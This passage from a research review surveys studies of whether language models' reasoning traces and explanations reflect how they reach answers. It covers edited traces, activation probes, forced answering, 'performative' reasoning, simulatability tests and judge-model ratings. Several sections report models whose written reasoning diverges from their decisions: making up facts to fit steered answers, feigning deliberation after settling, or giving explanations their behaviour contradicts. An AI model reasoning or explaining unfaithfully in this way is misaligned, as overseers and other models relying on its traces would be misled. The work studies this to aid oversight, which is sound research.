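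Xiong and colleagues call the last column of the table reliance on the trace, but a model can also score high there by ignoring the rewritten ending, because it will then give the same answer both times. QwQ seems to have done this, since its GPQA score is the highest in that column and the lowest in the one before it.

A low match rate is also weaker evidence that the answer is independent of the reasoning than it looks, because the edit changes only the ending. If a thousand words of reasoning support B and the last sentence asserts C, a model that answers B has arguably followed the trace better than one that answers C. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy when the earlier steps were right, but they were testing whether an overseer could rely on the conclusion. The last conclusion in a trace may not be the answer the model gave, so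 a developer who passes the trace to another model should pass on the answer too.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) put the flawed reasoning at the start of the trace so that no earlier reasoning could contradict it. OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly mistaken argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, and 12 open reasoning models continued from it. A model had to meet two conditions to pass. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to support the same option, or explain any change of position, both with and without the inserted argument. Second, the insertion had to change either the position taken in the later reasoning or the answer.

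By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they changed position without explanation. The failures were most common in mathematics and code, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict its faithfulness. The 49.7% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary traces contradict their answers, because half of the test uses a trace that someone else began. The second condition is also debatable because, taken literally, it fails a model that spots the inserted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer. Xiong and colleagues would count that as a success.

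Both studies found signs that reinforcement learning can make a model's answer depend less on its trace. Skywork-OR1, which was made by training the distilled 32B model further with reinforcement learning, matched the rewritten conclusions less often than the distilled model did (50% versus 82% on MMLU). Han, Lee and Do found that some models were less faithful when developers had added reinforcement learning to training on examples. These comparisons involve few models, and the training data changed along with the method.

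### Why an edit can leave the answer unchanged

An answer can stay the same after an edit to the trace because the model ignores the trace, or because the trace contains the same information somewhere else. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two Qwen models acted as agents managing files, some of which were locked. After an agent had finished its reasoning, the researchers changed a file's status in the trace from locked to unlocked, which almost never changed what the agent did with the file. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained a later statement that report.txt was the only unlocked file, and the agent left alpha.log where it was.

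The agents did register the change. In Qwen3-8B, an internal measure of whether the file was locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, well towards the edited value. But the text already contained the plan, and the agents followed it. The edit therefore tests how the agent uses a finished trace and can't show whether the stated fact mattered when the agent made the plan.

Arithmetic shows the same redundancy at a smaller scale. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds numbers in writing by blocking it from attending to chosen parts of its own working while it wrote the rest. Blocking the step that used a carried 1 did little more damage than blocking a random step, apparently because the carry already appeared in the previous step. Blocking both steps cut the share of correct sums from 93%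 to 54%, while blocking a random pair cut it to 79%. Blocking both carry steps also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop. Still, testing one step at a time would have wrongly suggested that the model did not use the written carry.

A model may also notice that text has been edited and discount it, but this probably explains little of the results above. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models detect such changes with very modest accuracy. The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own, so a receiving model is unlikely to notice if someone has altered the trace it reads.

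### Reading the answer before the trace is finished

Researchers can also stop a trace partway through and check whether the model already has its answer. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers record activations at many points in many traces, label each with the answer that the model eventually gave, and train the probe to predict that label. If the probe also predicts the model's answers to new questions, the activations contain information about those answers. Another way, forced answering, needs no training. Researchers cut the trace short, ask the model to answer immediately, and look at the probability it gives each option.

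*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both tools on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and compared the tools with a monitor that saw only the text. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far, then either named the answer the trace had indicated or replied that it could not yet tell. It is a reasonable stand-in for a receiving model that has only the text to rely on.

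On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace. The monitor could do so only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into twentieths and compared how fast the accuracies rose:

performativity = average of |change in probe accuracy − change in monitor accuracy|

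A value near 0 means that the two rise together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on the harder GPQA questions tracked its internal state much less closely than R1's did. Forced answering, which involves no training, showed the same pattern, with 0.505 and 0.010 for R1. This suggests that the lower GPQA scores don't simply result from the probes working worse there because they were trained on MMLU.

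Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned one option over 90% probability from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A model that received this trace might conclude that the question was difficult or the answer doubtful. Smaller models distilled from R1 reasoned less performatively on the same questions, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

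Expressions of doubt were still somewhat informative. In R1's MMLU traces where the probe's reading stayed above 90% throughout, about 2 steps in 100 contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a change of approach, compared with 4.5 in 100 in the other traces. The timing of these steps was not consistently related to shifts in the probe's reading. A receiving model could therefore treat frequent backtracking as weak evidence of real uncertainty, but not as a sign of exactly when R1's confidence changed.

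Boppana and colleagues also stopped R1's traces on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so for most of these questions the rest of the trace wasn't needed to get the right answer.

The remaining text can still be a real check on the answer. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, and the traces with steady confidence are by definition those in which no check changed anything. In another example, R1 was working out what a line of Python would print, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer. Cutting the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

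### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which the answer no longer changes. They forced an answer after every sentence in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

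Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

and the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest Δ_i. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence did most of the work. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after only 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

Before the boundary, the models often had some confidence in one or more other answers and then dropped them, which looks like real deliberation. After it, the traces still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but the answer's probability stayed high. The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after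 it.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the later text. For the first figure, the researchers deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only the corrupted first part. For the second, the model still had the first part intact, so we would expect the corruption to do less damage. The later text still had some effect, since 28% of the answers changed when the researchers altered half the numbers in it. Scalena and colleagues also warn that the later text may serve purposes their test can't measure, such as supporting later turns in a conversation.

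Forced answering has its own problem, because asking for an immediate answer changes the model's situation. Dalton tested the final version of Olmo on 100 additions of two- or four-digit numbers. It got 98% right with no written reasoning, 95% with its complete working, and 17% when Dalton cut the working off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer. Since the model could add without any working, the partial results probably led it to the wrong numbers.

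In a separate set of longer sums, Dalton counted an answer as settled only once it was correct at every later point too. Halfway through the working, at most 19% of cases in any condition had settled. This seems to conflict with the early boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found, but they had excluded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Forced answering at a single point can't distinguish an answer that is available at the start from one that is stable from then on.

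### Answers chosen before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went back to the moment before the first word of reasoning. They used five small instruction-tuned models, which write out steps when asked but are not reasoning models, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and took the difference:

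w = (mean activation before "yes") − (mean activation before "no")

The probe scores a new question by how closely its activation points in the direction w. Cox and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing would give 0.5. On questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, the probe's AUC was at least 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

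They then added multiples of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same size. In some of the resulting traces, the model made up facts to fit the new answer. One model accepted an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi after writing that he is a basketball player. In other traces, the model reasoned correctly but gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. For example, one model worked out that a sports car was the oldest of three vehicles and then agreed that it was the newest. A receiving model could catch either error by checking the facts and the logic, but it could not learn from either trace that adding w had changed the answer.

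The steering results are harder to interpret than the probe results. Cox and colleagues kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, which may have biased the choice of the last word directly. Their judge model flagged 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered traces as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which suggests that steering often just damaged the reasoning. The results also carried over poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried. The probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. As Cox and colleagues suggest, reasoning models may rely more on the trace to determine the answer, though one model is weak evidence for this.

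A simpler experiment in the same study is more relevant to models that receive explanations. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. On questions about anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer in 6% of cases when the reasoning was missing and in 78% when it was misleading. The model usually didn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer, but misleading reasoning still changed the answer in most cases.

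Dalton found the same thing when passing text between versions of a model. An early version of Olmo had written faulty working for 10 sums that both it and the final version could answer correctly without working. After reading the faulty working, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all 10 sums and the final version on 7. The sample is small, but it shows that an explanation can determine a receiving model's answer even on a question the model could have answered correctly alone. The risk is the same whether or not the explanation determined the first model's answer.

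### Is a readable answer a decision?

Most of the probe results suggest that a model has decided on an answer if a classifier can read that answer from its activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether a probe might instead be picking up the next word. A model that considers several candidates in its trace names them one after another, and just before it names one, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name.

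To distinguish predicting the next candidate from predicting the final answer, the researchers took reasoning that named a wrong candidate before first naming the right one. They trained two probes on the token just before the wrong name, one to predict the next candidate and the other to predict the final answer. On a set of artificial puzzles, with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to its chance level of 19%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87% and 24%. Near the end of the reasoning, probe accuracy on the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before. On these puzzles, a probe that successfully predicted the final answer would mostly have shown that the model was about to write it.

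The same researchers then found a case where this explanation fails. They ran Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model on MMLU and used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues, which draws on the whole trace so far. The final answer was now easier to predict than the next mention. The answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat its own by 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%, so it was not just solving the questions itself.

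The model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to vary the model and task under a single protocol failed because some probes did not train properly. This work therefore doesn't show which change reversed the result. But the second experiment makes it hard to dismiss the findings in *Reasoning Theater* as a side effect of the next word. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the activations seem to contain the eventual answer early.

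Researchers don't yet know whether that early answer is a decision or a first guess that the reasoning could still overturn. The Python example shows that a trace can overturn a guess the probe reads with 90% confidence. To settle the question in general, researchers would have to change the early signal and see whether the final answer changes too. Han, Kim and Jeon tried this by steering, but the method failed a check of whether it worked, changing none of 400 answers even at the point where the model was writing the answer. The steering results of Cox and colleagues come closer to settling the question, but mainly for non-reasoning models.

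A receiving model has none of these signals, so it can't determine from the text whether a paragraph of checking could have changed the answer or came after the answer was settled. It can still check whether the steps are correct, since that doesn't depend on when the first model settled on its answer. But it has less reason to treat the length of the trace, or the number of times it rechecks the answer, as evidence that the answer is right.

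## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

A receiving model can use an explanation to predict how the first model will answer other questions, even though it can't see when that model settled on its answer. Some researchers judge an explanation by whether those predictions are correct. This approach avoids a weakness of cue tests, which measure nothing when a model ignores the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models will ignore cues more often as they improve.

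### Predicting the answers to new questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) introduces a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how accurately a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to new, related questions (counterfactuals). For example, if a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

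A language model first writes a set of new questions to which the explanation seems relevant. For each new question x′, a reader either infers the answer h(x′) that the explained model would give or decides that the explanation implies no answer. Let C* be the questions for which the reader could infer an answer, and let o(x′) be the answer that the model actually gives. The two measures are

precision = (number of questions in C* where h(x′) = o(x′)) / (number of questions in C*)

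generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of questions in C*)

Suppose there are ten new questions. A reader can infer the model's answer to eight of them from the explanation, and six of those inferences are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and the other two questions don't count. If the average similarity across the 28 pairs of those eight questions is 0.3, generality is 0.7. The explanation "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. Both measures are necessary because an explanation could achieve high precision by implying very little.

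Annotators can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model's explanation of why a monkey would not outlive a human compared their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, and others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation, using ordinary knowledge for anything the explanation left out. This rule can penalise a model for lacking that knowledge. For example, a model's explanation may state that omnivores can use chopsticks. If the model lacks the information that pigs are omnivores, it can answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation.

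On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4's explanation was that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. To check the measure, the researchers had a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can at least detect very bad explanations.

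People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. This is direct evidence for the worry that training a model to write explanations people like won't make those explanations more predictive.

### Guessing with and without the explanation

A reader who knows something about Morocco might have guessed GPT-4's answers just as well without the explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. Later studies therefore have a predictor guess the model's answer to a new question twice. The first time, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question. The second time, it also sees the explanation. The simulatability gain is the accuracy of the second guesses minus the accuracy of the first.

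When the first guess is usually right, there is little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. The normalised gain was about 35%, because accuracy rose by 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points.

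The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and the new case is another patient whose profile differs in at most two features, such as age. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models' explanations helped more, up to a modest size, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The researchers reached the same conclusions using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

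The averages conceal some bad cases. For each model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved, contradicting that explanation. The normalised gain on these moral dilemmas averaged only 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning that its explanations made the predictions worse overall.

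A model's explanation might also help only because any sensible explanation of the same answer would. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points across the five families. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was consistent across all the families, and the researchers see it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from the other families still provided about 90% of the benefit, so a high gain is weak evidence that a model has reported anything only it could know. The shared part of the explanations could still be faithful, since two models may decide for the same reasons.

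The gain also depends on the predictor. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already more accurate without explanations. Without explanations, all five too often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't, and explanations reduced this error by about a third to a half. Part of the measured benefit therefore comes from correcting the predictors' bias.

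Hase and Potts train models by rewarding traces that help a simulator predict the model's answers. Among their general questions, they kept only those where the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so that the simulator could not succeed by simply answering the question. They also scored each trace separately, which can reveal many cases of help and harm that a small average gain would hide. A trace was actively helpful if it turned a wrong prediction into a right one and actively harmful if it did the reverse.

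A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests overlook this and that researchers should not treat a single run as decisive. For two models, Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The normalised gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

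Even a perfect score would not prove that an explanation describes the model's process. Suppose a marking model gives high marks to long answers, but its explanation is that it rewards detail. Because long answers usually contain more detail, the explanation will predict most of the marks. It will fail only on answers that are short and detailed or long and vague, so the score depends on whether the new cases include any. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could use them to predict anything.

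### Do people benefit as much as judge models?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test with 28 people and two judge models. The people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct guesses out of 700 and could easily be chance. But they became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, though some of that rise may have come from looking at the question a second time.

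The judge models seemed to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains are hard to compare with the human ones because the judges could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, below the 50% expected by chance, presumably because refusals counted as errors. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to guess. On the questions that both had answered, the judge and the people agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

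This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But their annotators were deciding what an explanation logically implied, which is a narrower task than predicting what a model will say. The annotators also agreed only moderately on the yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.50) and less on a second task about preferred responses (0.27), so a judge model can match that level of agreement and still be a poor substitute for a person.

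The type of new question also mattered. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the new question changed only a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", and 36% when it reversed an assumption. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the new question supplied extra context and lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 guesses per type, but the judges' gains also varied by question type, and the two judges gained most on different types.

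Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied to the new question. One participant read that a US programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about whether schools guarantee lunch. A comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs led another participant to abandon a correct guess and predict that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

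### When the explanation gives the answer away

Early simulation tests had a more basic problem, called answer leakage. They asked a reader to predict the model's answer to the same question the explanation was about, so the explanation could give the answer away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people did this about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. There is often good reason for an explanation to state the conclusion, and they did not consider it a fault. But if leakage raises an explanation's score, the score can't be used to distinguish useful reasoning from a restated answer.

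Their solution was to check first whether a simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If so, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two averages equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

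Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 100 raise it by 4. The ordinary average gain is 36.4 points, but the adjusted score is 22 because it weights the two groups equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that the adjustment can fail when leakage is very common. At a leakage rate of 97%, for instance, 30 of 1,000 explanations would determine half the score.

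Testing a predictor on new questions stops it from copying an answer stated in the explanation, but the explanation can still contain facts that the predictor lacks. This matters for a later comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small instruction-tuned models answered the questions from the passage. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question, first without and then with an explanation of that model's answer to the first question.

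Some explanations were reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, some were rationales that it wrote afterwards, and the rest were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. The researchers found these parts by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect. They then put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it as a fluent sentence. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

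| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The same evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

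Hong and Roth's judge apparently did not see the passage that the models had read. Their formal description includes the passage in what the judge sees, but the prompts they published contain only the questions, the model's answer and, in the second phase, the explanation. Any explanation that repeated part of the passage would therefore help the judge answer the second question itself. This may partly explain why reasoning written before an answer seems to reveal far more about a model than a rationale written after it.

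In one of their examples, the model's reasoning practically contained the answer to the second question, which asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted a date. The reasoning noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, not an Eastern one, and after seeing it the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

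Hong and Roth also had the judge predict one model's answers using another model's reasoning. This gave 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own reasoning. When the judge predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, Qwen's added 22.8 and Mistral's added 19.0. As in the swaps by Mayne and colleagues, some of the shared benefit may reflect reasons that the models have in common. But here much of it probably comes just from information about the passage. A randomly chosen sentence from the passage, with no special connection to Llama's answer, added 4.5 points.

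Leakage could also explain why reasoning did so much better than rationales written after the answer. The prompt for the reasoning told the models to cite evidence from the passage at every step, while the prompt for the rationales asked for one to three sentences. The advantage disappeared when the test questions did not depend on a passage. Chen and colleagues found similar precision for both kinds of explanation, and in Hong and Roth's earlier study, the rationales did very slightly better.

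It probably isn't the whole explanation. Hong and Roth also trained a small student model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training text. At test time, the student saw the passage but no explanation, so it could not copy from one. Training on Llama's reasoning still improved the student's predictions by 15.3 points, compared with 0.5 for Llama's later rationales. For Mistral, though, the later rationales helped slightly more, by 4.3 points against 3.3. Repeating the original test with the passage shown to the judge in both phases would be a more direct check. Until then, the table is better evidence of how much an uninformed reader learns from each format than of how faithfully each format describes a model.

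### Asking a judge to rate the explanation

Asking a judge model to rate an explanation takes less work than simulation, which requires many new questions and predictions. Arunkumar V (2026) tested such ratings in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using a task where a program could check the result. Language models explained why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for a benefit or for access to a document.

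In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B's explanation gave the family's excess assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. The explanation was true but did not mention the home, and a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again because of it.

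Arunkumar V says that an explanation gives recourse if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. A denial can have several separate reasons, each a minimal set of facts that is enough to deny the request. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason. If the person's assets are one reason and their home is another, an explanation that cites only the assets doesn't give recourse. In six of the seven rule systems, citing only one correct reason failed to give recourse in at least 95% of the denials that had several.

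Three judge models then rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models, on a scale from 1 to 5, on whether the reasons were correct and whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved. The last two columns give the AUC for distinguishing explanations that give recourse from those that don't, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUC of the correctness rating | AUC of the outcome rating |
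|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The high correctness ratings were partly deserved, since most of the explanations did cite a rule that had caused the denial. But the ratings barely distinguished these explanations from the ones that didn't, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56. The judges were therefore poor at assessing correctness, and their ratings were also a poor guide to recourse. Two of the judges did very well when asked about the outcome, so they could evidently do the necessary reasoning but did not apply it when asked only whether the reasons were correct.

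A rating of overall quality also worked well when the judges gave it right after the outcome rating. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so some of the rating's accuracy came from the preceding question. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation will help someone act should ask the judge that question directly. The developer would also need some cases with known outcomes to check the judge's accuracy, because no one could tell from Qwen's ratings alone that its AUC was only 0.67.

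Reasoning also improved the explanations. With reasoning switched on, or set to high effort in one case, four open models gave recourse in 89% to 99% of denials with several reasons, up from 40% to 77%. The rate fell to between 62% and 94% when there were four or more separate reasons. These figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts as giving recourse if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, even a change it never suggests. When Arunkumar V prompted three small models to say what the person should change and then applied exactly those changes, the request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had counted as giving recourse.

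The models in this study explained decisions made by explicit rules, not their own decisions. The results therefore concern whether explanations are correct and useful, not whether they are faithful to the model that wrote them. The rules also made it possible to calculate the right answer to the outcome question. A judge that rates an explanation of why a message is abusive usually has no such rules.

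### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Measures that aim directly at faithfulness can also contradict each other. Suppose a model reads the review "not bad, superb acting" and gives a 0.9 probability that it is positive. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "not". Two common criteria compare the model's score s for the full text x with its score after an edit:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the highlighted words)

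comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the highlighted words)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted words are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are deleted. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose the full review scores 0.9. If "superb" alone scores 0.9 and the review without it scores 0.8, highlighting "superb" gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.1. If "not" alone scores 0.4 and the review without it scores 0.5, highlighting "not" gives a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. "Superb" is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness.

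Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight such criteria in a common form to find out where they differ. Each criterion compares the original input with some altered inputs, scores the model's response to each alteration, and combines the scores, usually by averaging them. The criteria fall into three families:

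- Two test whether the importance values in an explanation predict how the model's score changes when parts of the input change.
- Three, including comprehensiveness, test whether the score moves when the researcher removes or disturbs the features that the explanation identifies.
- Three, including sufficiency, test whether those features are enough to support the answer, or whether the answer survives changes to everything else.

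Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria mostly share an idea of faithfulness, that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. The criteria differ on what that claim is. A highlighted word could mean either that the answer depends on the word or that the word is enough for the answer. Better measurement can't resolve this ambiguity, so an evaluator has to choose a reading that suits the explanation's purpose and defend the choice.

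The public housing case has the same structure. The family's assets were sufficient for the denial, but the family would have been denied without them too. One sufficient reason may be enough for an auditor checking whether the decision was lawful, but the family needs to know what would change the result.

Shanklin and colleagues analyze only explanations that highlight or score parts of the input, but their analysis seems to extend to written reasoning, where the claims are even less definite. For example, Young compared conflicting ways of scoring the cue test. Some tested whether the trace mentions the cue, and others tested whether it gives the cue as a reason. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same traces and reporting a range instead of a single figure.

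Some disagreements come from flawed measures. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency and related criteria to reasoning traces. It measures sufficiency by how uncertain the answer remains once the trace is known. When tested on two models, one of which was supposed to be more faithful, some of the paper's measures ranked the other model higher. The measures that block the model's attention to parts of the text also seemed to respond to how uncertain the model was about its answer, so the researchers relied mainly on measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes.

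The table sets out what a good result on each measure can and cannot show.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cue test | The explanation reports an influence that researchers planted | Whether it reports other influences |
| Simulation precision | Readers' expectations about related questions come true | Whether readers needed the explanation to form them |
| Gain between the two phases | The explanation improves a particular predictor's guesses | Whether it describes the model's process or supplies missing facts |
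| Leakage-adjusted score | The explanation helps beyond stating the answer | Much at all, when nearly every explanation states the answer |
| Comparison with another model's explanation | Part of the gain is specific to the model | Whether the shared part is faithful |
| Transfer utility | A trace helps a weaker model answer correctly | Whether the trace reflects how the first model decided |
| Rating of plausibility or correctness | The reasons look convincing to the rater | Why the model decided, or whether acting on the reasons would work |
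| Judge's rating of the outcome | Acting on the explanation would probably work, if the judge is strong enough | Whether the judge is strong enough |
| Sufficiency | The cited evidence is enough for the answer | Whether the answer would change without it |
| Comprehensiveness | The answer depends on the cited evidence | Whether that evidence is enough by itself |

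## Does a judge model's written rationale support its verdict?

Judge models write explanations as well as rate them. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, lists three things a judge can produce: a verdict such as a score or ranking, an explanation of that verdict, and feedback for improving the work. A second model that receives the explanation may treat it as the reason for the verdict. This is safe only if the explanation supports the verdict, makes true claims, and reflects what actually led to the verdict.

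### How a judge produces a critique and a score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common setup for judging responses to open-ended questions. The judge receives a question, a response and one criterion from a list written for that question. It returns a critique, which explains why the response does or doesn't meet the criterion, and a verdict of true or false. In an example from their prompt, a user asks whether to go to the hospital if unconscious, and the response advises staying at home. The criterion is that the response should tell the user to go to the hospital. The critique is that the response did not do this, and the verdict is false.

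A program then combines the verdicts on all the criteria:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

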